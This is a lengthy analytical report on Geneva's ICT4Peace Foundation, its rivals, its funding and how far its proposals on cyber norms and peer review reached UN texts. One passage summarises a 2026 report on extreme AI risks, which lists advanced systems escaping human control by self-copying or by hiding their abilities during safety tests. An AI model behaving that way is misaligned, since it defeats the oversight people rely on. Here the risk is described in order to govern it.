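# ICT4Peace Foundation: its standing among Geneva's digital diplomacy organisations and its influence on cyber norms and military AI

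## ICT4Peace and the Geneva organisations around it

The ICT4Peace Foundation is a small think tank in Geneva that works on digital technology in war, crisis and peacemaking. ICT stands for "information and communications technology", the UN's usual term for what others call "cyber". The foundation first worked on crisis management and peacebuilding, then added state conduct in cyberspace in 2007 and autonomous weapons and other uses of AI in 2016. The latest items in its *Activities* list, which runs to November 2026, mostly concern extreme risks from advanced AI, such as AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction and irreversible loss of human control.

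Several larger organisations in Geneva work on the same subjects as ICT4Peace, and much of the record of the foundation's achievements comes from the foundation itself. Both facts matter in judging its influence.

### From summit project to foundation

The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) was a UN summit in two phases. According to Digital Watch's *World Summit on the Information Society* page, the first was held in Geneva on 10–12 December 2003 and the second in Tunis on 16–18 November 2005, and companies, engineers and civil society could take part alongside governments. Switzerland hosted the first phase, and Daniel Stauffacher, a Swiss diplomat, was in charge of the preparations. According to a biography at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, he was Special Representative and Ambassador of the Swiss government for WSIS and for an earlier UN summit on social development from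 1999 to 2005. A note in a United Nations (2005) book on the summit describes him as "a lead figure of the host country".

Stauffacher launched ICT4Peace in December 2003 as a project with Swiss government support, according to ICT4Peace's *History*. In 2005 the project and a UN task force published a report on the use of ICT before, during and after conflicts, with a foreword by Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General. The foundation attaches more weight to a single paragraph in that year's Tunis Commitment.

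The Tunis Commitment is a political declaration, not a treaty, that heads of state and government adopted at the second phase of the summit. Its stated priorities are paying for digital development, internet governance and follow-up (WSIS, 2005), so peace was a side topic. In paragraph 36, the leaders "value the potential of ICTs to promote peace and to prevent conflict" and list uses: early-warning systems, peaceful settlement of disputes, humanitarian action (including the protection of civilians), peacekeeping, and reconstruction after a war. The paragraph doesn't oblige anyone to act. A later document on the website of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, quotes it and calls for more work on the subject.

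ICT4Peace credits Stauffacher with proposing paragraph 36 as the Swiss delegate, with the support of Tunisia, the host. That is plausible, since he had the position and the motive. But he acted as a government's negotiator, and the foundation did not yet exist. An early ICT4Peace note (2007) nevertheless lists the "negotiation and adoption" of paragraph 36 among the activities carried out so far. The difference matters because Stauffacher could table text in 2005 as Switzerland's representative, whereas the foundation has to persuade someone else to table it.

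Stauffacher incorporated the foundation in Geneva in March 2006 with Maria Cattaui and Alain Modoux, according to ICT4Peace's *In Action since 2004* (2020). Directories give different founding years. The Geneva Internet Platform's *ICT for Peace Foundation* entry gives 2007, although its own text describes a think tank active since 2003. Digital Watch's *ICT for Peace Foundation* entry and another copy of the Geneva Internet Platform entry give 2003, while On Think Tanks, a directory of research institutes, gives 2004. None explains the year it gives. The year 2003 clearly refers to the project. The best guess is that 2007 marks the start of regular work. In an interview that ICT4Peace (2007) published that September, Stauffacher said the foundation had been operating for a short period and counted "a minimum of funding" among its main achievements.

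### People and money

Stauffacher remains the public face of the foundation. A 2024 copy of the ICT4Peace website lists him as founder, president and board member. Anne-Marie Buzatu has been executive director since 12 December 2022, according to an ICT4Peace announcement. She is an international lawyer and former web developer who spent nearly 12 years at DCAF, another Geneva foundation, which works on the governance of police, armies and private security firms. There she led the drafting of an international code of conduct for private security companies, and ICT4Peace's work since she joined reflects that background. The foundation's leaders are well connected, and most come from diplomacy. The same announcement names Martin Dahinden, a Swiss ambassador, as vice-chair, and at the end of 2019 the board also included Michael Møller, a former head of the UN's Geneva office.

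Its finances are much harder to describe. Neither ICT4Peace's *2023 Year End and Outlook 2024 Report* (2024) nor its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) contains a budget total or a headcount. Accounts do exist, because the foundation must report audited results every year to the Swiss federal authorities that supervise it. The public documents show funding for individual projects. The Swiss foreign ministry paid for a 2022 study of how private security firms use digital technology, as also noted in Buzatu's biography at ICoCA, the body that oversees the code of conduct. The ministry also supported a follow-up toolkit for companies and agreed in 2025 to fund an online version. Britain financed a policy paper on cyber law for the Organization of American States. There is also a Friends of ICT4Peace Foundation in the United States, and Buzatu is on its board, according to her ICT4Peace profile.

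Swiss support goes beyond grants. When the International Organisation of La Francophonie, the association of French-speaking states, set up a working group on digital policy, Switzerland designated ICT4Peace to chair it and to be the main editor of its report. In April 2025 the foundation joined the Swiss delegation to a technology fair in Marrakech. The directories list ICT4Peace as independent, and nothing suggests that the Swiss government dictates its positions. But the government backed the original project, is the foundation's most visible funder today and sometimes gives it a role that a private think tank could not get on its own. Without published accounts, outsiders cannot tell what share of the budget comes from Swiss support.

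### Five neighbours

DiploFoundation, usually called Diplo, is the organisation most like ICT4Peace. The governments of Malta and Switzerland set it up to train diplomats, especially those from small and developing countries, and it teaches mostly online. DiploFoundation's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) shows income of €3.15 million, up from €2.86 million the year before, 51 staff and associates, and 30 certificate courses. The Maltese government funds scholarships, the European Union pays for a project on civil society in internet governance, and other partners include the Swiss development agency and the Ford Foundation. ICT4Peace also trains diplomats in the same subjects, sometimes for the same clients, such as the Organization of American States.

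The Geneva Internet Platform (GIP) is an initiative of the Swiss authorities that Diplo operates, not a separate organisation. Jovan Kurbalija heads both Diplo and the platform, and Diplo's income statement has no separate line for the GIP. The platform briefs diplomats on digital policy, runs a circle for the technology attachés at Geneva missions and produces the Digital Watch observatory, an online reference service. It presents itself as neutral, so it does not campaign for particular rules, and this gives it a reach among governments that an advocate lacks.

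UNIDIR, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, is an autonomous institute within the UN. Most of its funding comes from voluntary contributions by states, with a small grant from the UN's regular budget, and its director reports to the General Assembly each year. Its researchers write on both cyber security and military AI, and they have advised the chairs of UN cyber negotiations. This makes UNIDIR a formidable competitor for outside think tanks that propose norms, since a chair who wants a background paper can get one from within the UN.

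The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) teaches officers and officials and hosts discreet talks between adversaries. It is a foundation supported by the Swiss government and governed by 55 member states and the Canton of Geneva. GCSP's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts third-party funding at about 25% of the total. The main expense lines for 2025 total roughly CHF 16.1 million, about five times Diplo's income. That year, 1,960 people from more than 130 countries attended its courses and workshops. Its council is also an asset because it includes ambassadors from China, France, India and Pakistan, several of them accredited to the Conference on Disarmament, the standing arms-control forum in Geneva.

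The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) operates on a far larger scale. States gave it a mandate in the Geneva Conventions to protect victims of war, and it acts as guardian of international humanitarian law, the law that limits how wars may be fought. Governments provide most of its money, more than a billion francs a year. The Foundation for the ICRC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes an internal digital programme with an estimated budget of CHF 120 million for 2024–2027, of which the foundation, a private body, provides CHF 100 million. Spread evenly, the full budget is CHF 30 million a year, nearly twice GCSP's total spending.

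| Organisation | Mandate | Main funders | Published size | Access to negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICT4Peace | Policy proposals and training on technology and peace | Swiss and British project money; no full list | No budget or staff figure in the 2025 annual report | Accredited NGO |
| DiploFoundation | Training for diplomats | Malta, Switzerland, EU and other project partners | €3.15m income, 51 staff and associates (2024) | Accredited NGO |
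| Geneva Internet Platform | Briefings and neutral meeting ground | Swiss authorities | No separate line in Diplo's 2024 income statement | Convenes diplomats; no seat of its own |
| UNIDIR | Research for disarmament talks | Voluntary state contributions, small UN grant | Accounts go to the General Assembly each year | UN body; briefs and advises chairs |
| GCSP | Executive education and discreet dialogue | Switzerland; about 25% from third parties | About CHF 16.1m in expenses (2025) | Mainly through ambassadors on its council |
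| ICRC | Humanitarian law and protection of war victims | Mostly governments | CHF 120m for its digital programme alone (2024–2027) | Observer at the General Assembly; expert voice in weapons talks |

None of the six organisations has a vote, but states listen much more readily to the ICRC and UNIDIR than to the other four. ICT4Peace has neither a treaty mandate nor a place inside the UN, but it can make proposals without first getting consensus among member states, and it can publish criticism of government hacking that a neutral convenor would avoid.

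### New York for cyber, Geneva for weapons

Being based in Geneva is more useful in some negotiations than in others. States discuss ICT security mainly in New York, under the General Assembly's committee on disarmament. From 2004 to 2021 they did so in Groups of Governmental Experts (the cyber GGE), small groups of states that met in private and reported only when all members agreed. ICT4Peace (2026) lists consensus reports in 2010, 2013, 2015 and 2021. The 2015 report contains the 11 voluntary, non-binding norms of state behaviour that people usually mean by "cyber norms". Two Open-Ended Working Groups (OEWG), open to every UN member, ran in 2019–2021 and 2021–2025. In July 2025 states agreed on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism. Stauffacher mentions its first substantive session, in New York, in a 2026 speech published on the ICT4Peace website.

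Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) select and engage targets without human intervention once activated. States discuss them mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The CCW has its own Group of Governmental Experts (the LAWS expert group), which has met since 2017 and also decides by consensus. The General Assembly recently began a second set of talks on LAWS in New York.

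Talks on autonomous weapons are held in Geneva, within walking distance of ICT4Peace, the ICRC, UNIDIR and the other organisations in the table. The decisive meetings on cyber norms, which ICT4Peace took up nine years before autonomous weapons, are held in New York.

### Four grades of evidence

Organisations of this kind like to report that they "contributed to" an agreement. The phrase can mean almost anything from attending a session to drafting the text, and it helps to sort such claims by what the evidence behind them can bear:

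- Access means that the organisation was in the room. ICT4Peace took part in both OEWGs as an accredited NGO, and the UN disarmament office has a page of documents under its name (UNODA's *ICT4Peace Foundation*).
- Mention means that a text names the organisation or its work. By ICT4Peace's account, two Security Council resolutions of December 2017 did so, for a project against terrorist use of the internet.
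- Uptake means that an official text or a state's position contains the organisation's idea or wording, whatever the cause. ICT4Peace called in 2011 for norms of state conduct in cyberspace, and the cyber GGE agreed 11 of them in 2015.
- Shown causation means that a negotiator or a document credits the organisation. A record from another delegation naming Stauffacher as the author of paragraph 36 would qualify; his own foundation's account is a claim still in need of one.

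Uptake causes most of the confusion because it looks like success. The foundation made its call in 2011, but in September of that year China, Russia and two Central Asian states sent the General Assembly their own draft code of conduct for information security, and the cyber GGE had produced a consensus report the year before. The 2015 norms therefore had several possible sources, some of them military powers with Security Council vetoes, and a match between the foundation's proposal and the final text doesn't show which one mattered. The foundation may also have borrowed from the negotiations, since people who follow them closely hear which ideas are gaining support and put them into their next paper. An organisation that issues many recommendations over twenty years will also see some of them match later outcomes by chance.

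Asked in the 2007 interview how he would measure the foundation's impact, Stauffacher doubted that one could always establish a "clear cause and effect relation". He suggested two measures, mandatory checklists on the use of ICT in UN peacebuilding operations and a chapter on it in evaluations of those operations. These would show whether the UN had adopted the practices, but not who had pressed for them.

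A claim to have influenced a text is stronger if the proposal came first and earlier drafts lacked the idea. It is much stronger if the wording is so unusual that two people would be unlikely to choose it independently, and strongest if someone with nothing to gain confirms it. For paragraph 36, the foundation names the proposer, the office he held and the government that backed him, which is more detail than most such claims offer. A Tunisian or UN drafting record could settle whether the claim is correct.

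## What its partnerships and joint events in Geneva amount to

ICT4Peace calls itself a partner of many organisations in Geneva, which can mean at least four things: it has an entry in the other organisation's directory, its staff spoke at an event that someone else planned, the two co-hosted an event, or they produced something together, such as the commentary on cyber norms that ICT4Peace helped write with the UN disarmament office. Joint work is much better evidence than a directory entry that a larger organisation values ICT4Peace, because it takes up the larger organisation's staff time and puts its name on the result, while a directory entry takes almost no effort.

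Who describes the relationship also matters, because ICT4Peace gains more from a link with UNIDIR than UNIDIR does and so has more reason to describe it generously.

### Profiles, panels and a course

ICT4Peace mainly gets visibility from the Geneva Internet Platform, which carries a long profile of the foundation on its Digital Watch site, with an "Atlas 2.0 member" badge. The text reads as if ICT4Peace wrote it. It describes one of the foundation's toolkits as "groundbreaking" and opens a complaint that donors neglect cyber training with "Regretfully", which a neutral observatory wouldn't usually do. The profile shows that the platform counts ICT4Peace as part of the Geneva scene, but it isn't an independent assessment. Digital Watch does sometimes cover the foundation as news. *ICT4Peace hosts workshop to support preparations for Geneva 2027 AI Summit* (2026), for example, covers an event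 in Zurich that ICT4Peace hosted at the Swiss government's invitation.

ICT4Peace takes part in DiploFoundation's events as a guest. On 8 May 2026 its executive director, Anne-Marie Buzatu, joined a panel on whether cyber norms can cope with AI-driven attacks. According to ICT4Peace, the organisers were the Swiss foreign ministry, Diplo and their partners in the Geneva Dialogue on Responsible Behaviour in Cyberspace, a Swiss project on what companies and other non-state actors should do for security online. The project is close to ICT4Peace's core work, but when it began in 2018, the ministry's partners were the Geneva Internet Platform, UNIDIR, ETH Zurich and the University of Lausanne, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva Dialogue on Responsible Behaviour in Cyberspace* (2018). Three ICT4Peace experts, including Daniel Stauffacher, attended the first workshop, and ICT4Peace wrote that they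 were "honoured to be invited". *Geneva Dialogue on Responsible Behaviour in Cyberspace*, from the Permanent Mission of Switzerland to the United Nations, names DiploFoundation and the Swiss Confederation as the hosts.

Buzatu spoke at UNIDIR's main cyber event, the Cyber Stability Conference, in both 2025 and 2026. In the closing session on 12 May 2025, the other three speakers came from the Italian and Brazilian foreign ministries and the US State Department (UNIDIR, *Cyber Stability Conference 2025*, 2025). In 2026, she and an official of the Organization of American States discussed how to adapt the UN's framework on state conduct to AI (UNIDIR, *Cyber Stability Conference 2026*, 2026). The second invitation suggests that UNIDIR found the first worthwhile, and few NGOs share a platform with that many governments. But UNIDIR chose the themes, and its staff moderated every session at both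 conferences.

ICT4Peace's closest tie is with GCSP. On 14 and 15 March 2016 the two organisations ran a free workshop on cyber diplomacy for officials at Geneva's diplomatic missions. *Building Capacities for Cyber Security Negotiations* (ICT4Peace, 2016) describes lectures on the UN and regional talks, followed by an exercise in which participants had to draft a consensus text on a disputed principle. The lecturers included two active negotiators, Michele Markoff of the United States and Karsten Geier of Germany. Geier also chaired the fifth cyber GGE. The workshop was fully joint work, since GCSP's staff handled enquiries and ICT4Peace brought a course it had already run in other regions. But it took place ten years ago, and ICT4Peace had a much smaller part in the most recent event with GCSP, a report launch.

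### The launch of 6 July 2026

*The Essential Convergence: Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks* is a 90-page report from the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai. Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* credits it to the group's president, Sundeep Waslekar, and his team. In its announcement, ICT4Peace (2026) also describes the report as the group's work, "in cooperation with AI experts from the Global North and the Global South". The group co-hosted the launch with GCSP, ICT4Peace and the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC), which provided the auditorium.

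Waslekar and his team describe four kinds of extreme risk. Advanced AI could automate large cyberattacks, and its use in nuclear early-warning systems could leave leaders too little time to avoid a catastrophic mistake. It could help people without expert training make biological or chemical weapons. It could manipulate public opinion on a very large scale. Highly autonomous systems could permanently escape human control, for instance by copying themselves or hiding their abilities during safety tests.

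*The Essential Convergence* (GCSP, 2026) proposes a compact among states, with no central regulator. The compact would aim to prevent AI from enabling weapons of mass destruction and to prevent irreversible loss of human control. Mass manipulation counts as an extreme risk, but preventing it is not one of the compact's two main aims. Each state would keep its own laws and accept a common minimum: shared measures of how advanced a model is, evaluation before release, rigorous safety tests, protection of model weights against theft, and incident reporting. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. At the launch, according to ICT4Peace, Waslekar suggested treating models as high-risk above a computing threshold of 10^26 to 10^27 and keeping a register of dangerous incidents. A computing threshold is easy to write into a rule because developers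 know how much computing they used, but it is a poor guide to what a model can do, since better methods get more ability out of the same computing.

GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* sets out the evidence for the claim that states are already converging. China and the United Arab Emirates have published frameworks for the risks of frontier models, Brazil and South Korea have passed laws, the European Union and India have issued guidance, and the US Congress is debating thresholds and reporting rules. In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary also announced a planned protocol with China to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. The pattern is real, but the commitments differ greatly in strength. A law binds companies, guidance usually doesn't, and a bill under debate may never pass. Similar domestic rules also don't show that rival powers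 would accept obligations to each other, which a compact would require.

In a less familiar part of the report, Waslekar's team argue that countries that buy advanced AI but do not develop it have leverage through public procurement, market size, energy and minerals, and could use that leverage to refuse dangerous models. This "demand-side governance" would give governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America something to bargain with. It should work best on companies that sell access to their models under contract, because a government has far less control over a model whose weights anyone can download.

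Buzatu moderated the panel on this idea. Her four panellists came from an Indian university, the African Union, South Africa's science ministry and Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation. Jagan Chapagain, the IFRC's secretary general, and Thomas Greminger, GCSP's executive director, gave the opening speeches. Another panel included the heads of the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons and the Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator, a Swiss foundation that studies future technologies. ICT4Peace's documented contribution was to help host the event, moderate one panel and provide publicity. Neither it nor GCSP credits ICT4Peace with any of the research or drafting.

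GCSP's own descriptions of the partnership vary. Greminger (2026), in *Launch of the report on global compact on extreme AI risks*, thanked the IFRC and ICT4Peace for "their cooperation" but "most of all" wanted to congratulate Waslekar and his team. GCSP's web summary of the speech, *Speech* (2026), changed "cooperation" to "partnership". A third GCSP notice, *The essential convergence* (2026), names no co-host and states that GCSP organised the event on its own premises. The venue is almost certainly an error, because GCSP's programme and Buzatu (2026) both place the launch at the IFRC. The co-hosts were therefore more likely left out through carelessness than as a snub. In India, Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report* lists ICT4Peace among the organisations whose heads attended. Greminger's thanks are enough to support the claim that ICT4Peace co-hosted the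 launch.

Co-hosting did not mean endorsement. GCSP added a disclaimer that the views were not necessarily those of GCSP or its council, and ICT4Peace attached a shorter disclaimer to its own account. Greminger did say the approach "sounds like common sense to me", and ICT4Peace reported that the heads of major organisations promised to help advance the recommendations.

### Which Red Cross?

The IFRC and the ICRC are both based in Geneva, but Digital Watch's *ICRC established* explains that they are separate parts of the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement, alongside the 192 national societies. The IFRC is the federation of those societies and is best known for disaster relief, so co-hosting with it doesn't bring ICT4Peace any closer to the ICRC's role in weapons negotiations.

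ICT4Peace reports direct ties with the ICRC, beginning with workshops for ICRC staff in 2010 on social media and digital security. It also reports that its adviser Sanjana Hattotuwa spoke in an ICRC debate on misinformation and hate speech on 31 March 2021. The clearest example is a three-day course on the same subject for ICRC staff in October 2022, which appears in ICT4Peace's *OAS* (2022), a list of its training. These are services and guest appearances, and none of the accounts describes a standing partnership or comes from the ICRC. The ICRC's notice for the 2021 debate, *Digital Dilemmas Debate 3* (2021), describes the speakers only as "experts from the humanitarian sector, civil society and academia".

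ICT4Peace claims to have given the ICRC "strategic, high-level input" for well over a decade. It also wrote that an ICRC report on misinformation captured key points that Hattotuwa and others had made at the debate. It may have, but the ICRC notice already linked to several earlier articles on harmful information in conflicts, so the ideas were circulating before he spoke. This can't be called influence unless the ICRC credits him.

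### Geneva Cyber Week

UNIDIR and the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) run Geneva Cyber Week, but in 2026 ICT4Peace described itself as a "founding organisation of the Geneva Cyber Week". On 10 April 2025, UNIDIR (2025) announced that it and the ministry were launching the annual event, with the first edition on 12–16 May. It invited other organisations in Geneva to contribute sessions and did not name ICT4Peace. FDFA's *Digital International Geneva* (2026) also lists UNIDIR and the ministry as the organisers, with support from "the wider digital and cybersecurity community". At the time of the first edition, ICT4Peace said only that it was "supporting" the week.

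ICT4Peace contributed to the week's first edition, and ICT4Peace (2025) reports "active involvement" in a convening committee for the second, which met in September 2025. On a charitable reading, it therefore had some say in planning the 2026 programme. But the committee met after the first edition, so "founding participant" would be a fairer description of its role.

A second claim, in a headline in ICT4Peace's *AI, Autonomous Systems, Converging Technologies, Peace and Human Security*, wrongly places the July launch "during Geneva Cyber Week". The 2026 edition ran from 4 to 8 May, according to UNIDIR's *Geneva Cyber Week returns to advance global cooperation on cybersecurity* (2026), so the launch came two months later. It coincided with AI for Good, a UN summit on AI, and Buzatu reported it as part of that week. The error is probably a slip, but it links the launch to an event run by a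 UN institute and a government.

The foundation plays a respectable but fairly small part in the week. In 2025 Buzatu appeared at five events. ICT4Peace organised one of them, a cybersecurity course in Geneva for international organisations and NGOs, in cooperation with FIRST, a global association of teams that respond to cyber incidents. In 2026 the programme had nearly 90 events and about 1,000 participants. Buzatu spoke at at least four sessions, including one on military AI that the Swiss Cyber Officers Association organised. ICT4Peace co-organised only one, an hour-long session on international law with the consultancy Third Eye Legal, where the only speakers were Buzatu and the consultancy's founder.

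### Universities and the Paris Call

ICT4Peace's *Norms of Responsible Behaviour and Confidence Building Measures (CBMs) for the Cyberspace* also overstates the foundation's university teaching in a headline. It announces 2025 work with the University of Geneva as "ICT4Peace Leads Course on Cybersecurity Policy", but the text beneath describes one masterclass within the university's Digital Law Summer School. The foundation also taught on AI and sovereignty at the Geneva Graduate Institute that September. Such guest teaching shows that academics regard Buzatu as competent in her field, but it does not give the foundation a permanent place in either institution.

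The Paris Call offers better evidence, because the acknowledgement comes from a partner. French President Emmanuel Macron launched this non-binding declaration on security in cyberspace in 2018. Its Working Group 3 spent 2021 on how companies, NGOs and academics could take part in UN cyber talks, which ICT4Peace attends without a vote. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of more than 150 technology companies, chaired the group, and the French foreign ministry provided political leadership. In the group's final study, *Advancing the UN negotiations with a strong multistakeholder approach* (2021), the coalition thanks ICT4Peace and four other organisations, "each of which chaired one of our workshops".

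The study describes only three thematic workshops, so either some of the five chaired one together or the acknowledgement is loosely worded. ICT4Peace's workshop was most likely the first, in May 2021, which drew lessons from the code of conduct for private security companies whose drafting Buzatu had led. More than 80 people took part in the workshops, and the group then consulted its members on the study. ICT4Peace clearly took an active part in the work, but the acknowledgement doesn't show which recommendations, if any, came from the foundation.

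### Invitations, agendas and money

ICT4Peace has the most control over the agenda when it teaches. It designed its cyber diplomacy course, recruited serving negotiators to lecture, and ran the course with the African Union and the government of Singapore as well as with GCSP. ICT4Peace lists nine governments that paid for the course, and Digital Watch's *International cyber security policy and diplomacy capacity building program since 2014* also lists nine. Seven are on both lists: Australia, Britain, Germany, Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and Switzerland. That is broader support than the foundation's recent projects suggest.

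At most of the other events, someone else chose the subject and invited ICT4Peace to speak. The Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) is involved in many of them. It runs Geneva Cyber Week with UNIDIR and the Geneva Dialogue with Diplo, and it supported ICT4Peace's own course in 2025. The ministry funds digital initiatives across the city, but it gave UNIDIR and Diplo whole programmes to run, while ICT4Peace received support for particular projects and places on panels organised by others. Asked about Geneva's role in a May 2026 FDFA interview, State Secretary Alexandre Fasel said the city had many organisations active in digital governance. His examples, which did not include ICT4Peace, were UNIDIR, DCAF and two technology companies, Proton and Infomaniak.

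## How far its cyber proposals reached UN texts

ICT4Peace has put cyber proposals to UN negotiators since 2011. Most resembled ideas that states were already discussing. Cyber peer review, the proposal most clearly its own, has made the least progress.

### Norms and confidence-building measures

Paul Meyer, a retired ambassador and ICT4Peace's senior adviser, wrote nearly all of its submissions to the first OEWG. *ICT4Peace and the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on International Cybersecurity* (Meyer, 2021) reprints them with a foreword by Stauffacher. The foreword cites a December 2011 paper in which Stauffacher and two co-authors called for a code of conduct for cyber conflicts. The paper came about three months after the draft code from China, Russia and their partners.

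The idea of agreeing on norms was older still. The 2010 cyber GGE recommended further dialogue among states on norms. It also recommended confidence-building measures to make governments less likely to misread one another, such as exchanging national views on the use of ICT in conflict. Eggenschwiler (2020) quotes these recommendations in *Non-State Actors and Norms of Responsible Behaviour in Cyberspace*, an Oxford doctoral thesis.

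ICT4Peace describes its 2013 paper on confidence-building measures as one of the first sets of such measures for cyberspace. That may be right, but the cyber GGE had already recommended such measures in 2010, and the group that reported in 2013 had begun meeting in 2012. The group behind the 2015 norms started in 2014, so its members could have read both of the foundation's papers, but that is very weak evidence that they took up its proposals.

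### The 2017 commentary

The 2015 norms are short and leave a lot open. One, for example, is that states should take "reasonable steps" to protect the supply chain for digital products. In 2017 the UN disarmament office published a commentary on how to put the norms into practice. The researcher Eneken Tikk edited it, Stauffacher wrote the foreword, and more than 40 people contributed. It came out after the 2016–17 cyber GGE had failed to agree on a report, when the UN had no newer guidance.

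Stauffacher is "particularly proud" of the commentary, with reason, since few small NGOs produce a book under a UN imprint. But ICT4Peace shares the credit with Leiden University. Eggenschwiler first names both as co-sponsors, then later counts the commentary among the early work of the Hague Program for Cyber Norms, a Leiden research centre funded by the Dutch foreign ministry, without mentioning ICT4Peace.

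The commentary's effect on governments is much less clear. The foundation's 2021 volume names no state or later UN report that relied on it. Eggenschwiler looks to a different piece of work for signs that the Hague Program changed what governments do. The 2021 cyber GGE report, in which the experts expanded on each of the 11 norms, would be the best place to look for the commentary's influence.

### A pledge on critical infrastructure

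In October 2019 ICT4Peace called on governments, especially those with offensive cyber capabilities, to pledge publicly to respect the norm against attacking critical infrastructure such as water, electricity, transport and finance systems. The foundation contributed the idea of a public pledge, but the prohibition itself dates from the 2015 norm, which the call quotes in full.

ICT4Peace also wanted the pledge to go further than the norm. In December 2019 Meyer told delegates that the ban should hold in both peace and war, and that the 2015 experts had not limited it to peacetime. But their text covers only a state's activity "contrary to its obligations under international law" that intentionally damages infrastructure, and the law of war permits some attacks on installations that serve a military purpose. A government could accept the norm and still plan to disable an enemy's power station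 in wartime. ICT4Peace was asking governments to give up that option, and in its later submissions the foundation named none that had.

The idea of a public declaration did come up in the OEWG. According to ICT4Peace, the chair's summary of a meeting with non-governmental groups in December 2019 refers to it. Before the February 2020 session, the chair asked whether states should unilaterally declare that they would refrain from militarising ICT, and Meyer answered yes, pointing to the October call. A draft report in early 2021 encouraged states to reaffirm publicly that the 2015 report would guide them. This was the closest the OEWG came to calling for such a declaration, but it was a general promise about the whole 2015 report. Meyer found that the final version repeated the 2015 norm word for word, and asked whether repeating it would make states more likely to respect it.

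ICT4Peace sometimes failed to distinguish its own proposals from agreed norms. In September 2019 it presented seven priorities as a selection from the 11 agreed norms, but one of them, openness about the doctrine for offensive cyber operations, was not on that list. It was more careful in December, when Meyer suggested a ban on cyber operations against nuclear weapons complexes and credited earlier work by the think tanks Chatham House and the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The OEWG adopted no new measure of either kind.

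### Cyber peer review

The foundation's most original proposal deals with enforcement. Its model is the Universal Periodic Review of the UN Human Rights Council, in which states examine the human rights record of every UN member about once every four and a half years, with contributions from NGOs. ICT4Peace presented a cyber version at the OEWG in February 2020 and published the details in March. It would cover only the states, about 30 by its estimate, that had declared an offensive cyber capability, and it might take place every year. The review would have six stages:

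1. The state under review reports on its foreign cyber activity and on how it applies the UN norms.
2. Other parties, such as NGOs and companies, submit their own evidence on its conduct.
3. A secretariat compiles the reports and publishes them online.
4. Three states from outside the reviewed group question the state for half a day and write up findings and recommendations.
5. The state may reply in writing.
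6. An intergovernmental body considers the findings and the reply in a one-hour webcast session, where other states and non-governmental groups may also speak.

A state that conceals its operations is unlikely to disclose them in the first stage, so the review would need evidence from elsewhere. ICT4Peace had already proposed an independent network of experts to establish who was behind an attack, and it saw the two schemes as complementary. A weaker part of the design is that it selects states for review by their own declarations. A government could avoid review by never admitting to an offensive capability, so the scheme would penalise the more open states.

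Others raised similar ideas. On 3 December 2019, Meyer noted that someone had mentioned the human rights review the day before, and the foundation later wrote that several representatives had raised peer review at that meeting. Mexico had proposed that states report on how they carry out the norms. ICT4Peace said its plan would support Mexico's, but Meyer wanted such reports to be only one input to a review. In its submissions, the foundation does not name any state that endorsed the full scheme.

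The first OEWG draft, in March 2020, contained neither peer review nor the word "accountability". By early 2021 the word appeared once, in a sentence that ICT4Peace called opaque and proposed replacing. The final report of March 2021 did not contain the word. The OEWG did endorse a survey, proposed by Australia and Mexico, in which states may describe how they carry out the norms. The survey is voluntary, and no other state examines the answers. Meyer considered it the only substantive proposal that the OEWG endorsed.

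Meyer records no state objecting to peer review itself, so the reasons for its omission have to be inferred from states' positions on related questions. They disagreed about how international law applies to cyber operations, which would have left reviewers without an agreed standard. Some also resisted language criticising the spread of offensive capabilities, arguing that only their use mattered, though taken at face value that argument supports reviewing use. Eggenschwiler offers another explanation, which is that vagueness about the rules has let governments spy and sabotage without punishment. States that benefit from this had little reason to accept an annual public hearing, and because the report needed consensus, any one of them could have kept peer review out.

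Buzatu (2025) repeated the proposal to the second OEWG in *Informal Dialogue with Stakeholders on 13 February 2025*, again without success. In October 2025, Meyer wrote in *The Weaponisation of Cyberspace and a New “Global Mechanism” at the UN* that the new forum has an "accountability deficit" because it has no specific measure for holding states to account for their conduct in cyberspace. He accepts that states could use its meetings to accuse one another, but expects the accused to dismiss the charges as disinformation. His criticism is fair, although peer review would only reduce the problem, because the scheme contains no penalties and a state could dismiss a critical report in the same way.

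### A permanent UN forum

The Global Mechanism is the UN outcome that most closely matches an ICT4Peace proposal. In December 2020, ICT4Peace called for a "Committee on Cyber Security" under the General Assembly, with a secretariat called the Office of Cyber Affairs. Less than five years later, states agreed to create the Global Mechanism as a permanent forum.

In the autumn of 2020, however, a group of states put forward their own proposal, a Programme of Action that would bring the UN's cyber talks together in one permanent body. It was modelled loosely on a UN programme against the illegal trade in small arms. In its December text, the foundation welcomed the Programme of Action as already before the OEWG, so the call for a committee came later. By March 2021 the Programme of Action had about 50 sponsors.

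In February 2020, months before the Programme of Action appeared, Meyer asked the OEWG for a dedicated forum with a secretariat and suggested the Office of Cyber Affairs in the same speech. ICT4Peace was early in proposing a particular institution, but governments had already recognised the need, since earlier cyber GGEs had recommended regular institutional dialogue under the UN.

The details suggest that the Global Mechanism came mainly from the states' proposal, the Programme of Action. That proposal called for annual meetings, review conferences every four years and occasional thematic sessions. The Global Mechanism has an annual plenary, review conferences and two thematic groups, one on security issues and one on helping countries build capacity. ICT4Peace's December text doesn't set out such a timetable, and Meyer's description of the Global Mechanism doesn't include anything like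 an Office of Cyber Affairs.

In December 2020, before the first OEWG had finished, the General Assembly created a second one. The first group's final report then said that states should develop the Programme of Action further, including in the second group. ICT4Peace may have helped make the case for permanence, and Meyer praised the Programme of Action as the most practical option under discussion. But he described it only as "in line with" the foundation's long-standing call, and did not claim that its sponsors had taken the idea from ICT4Peace.

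### The Security Council's mention

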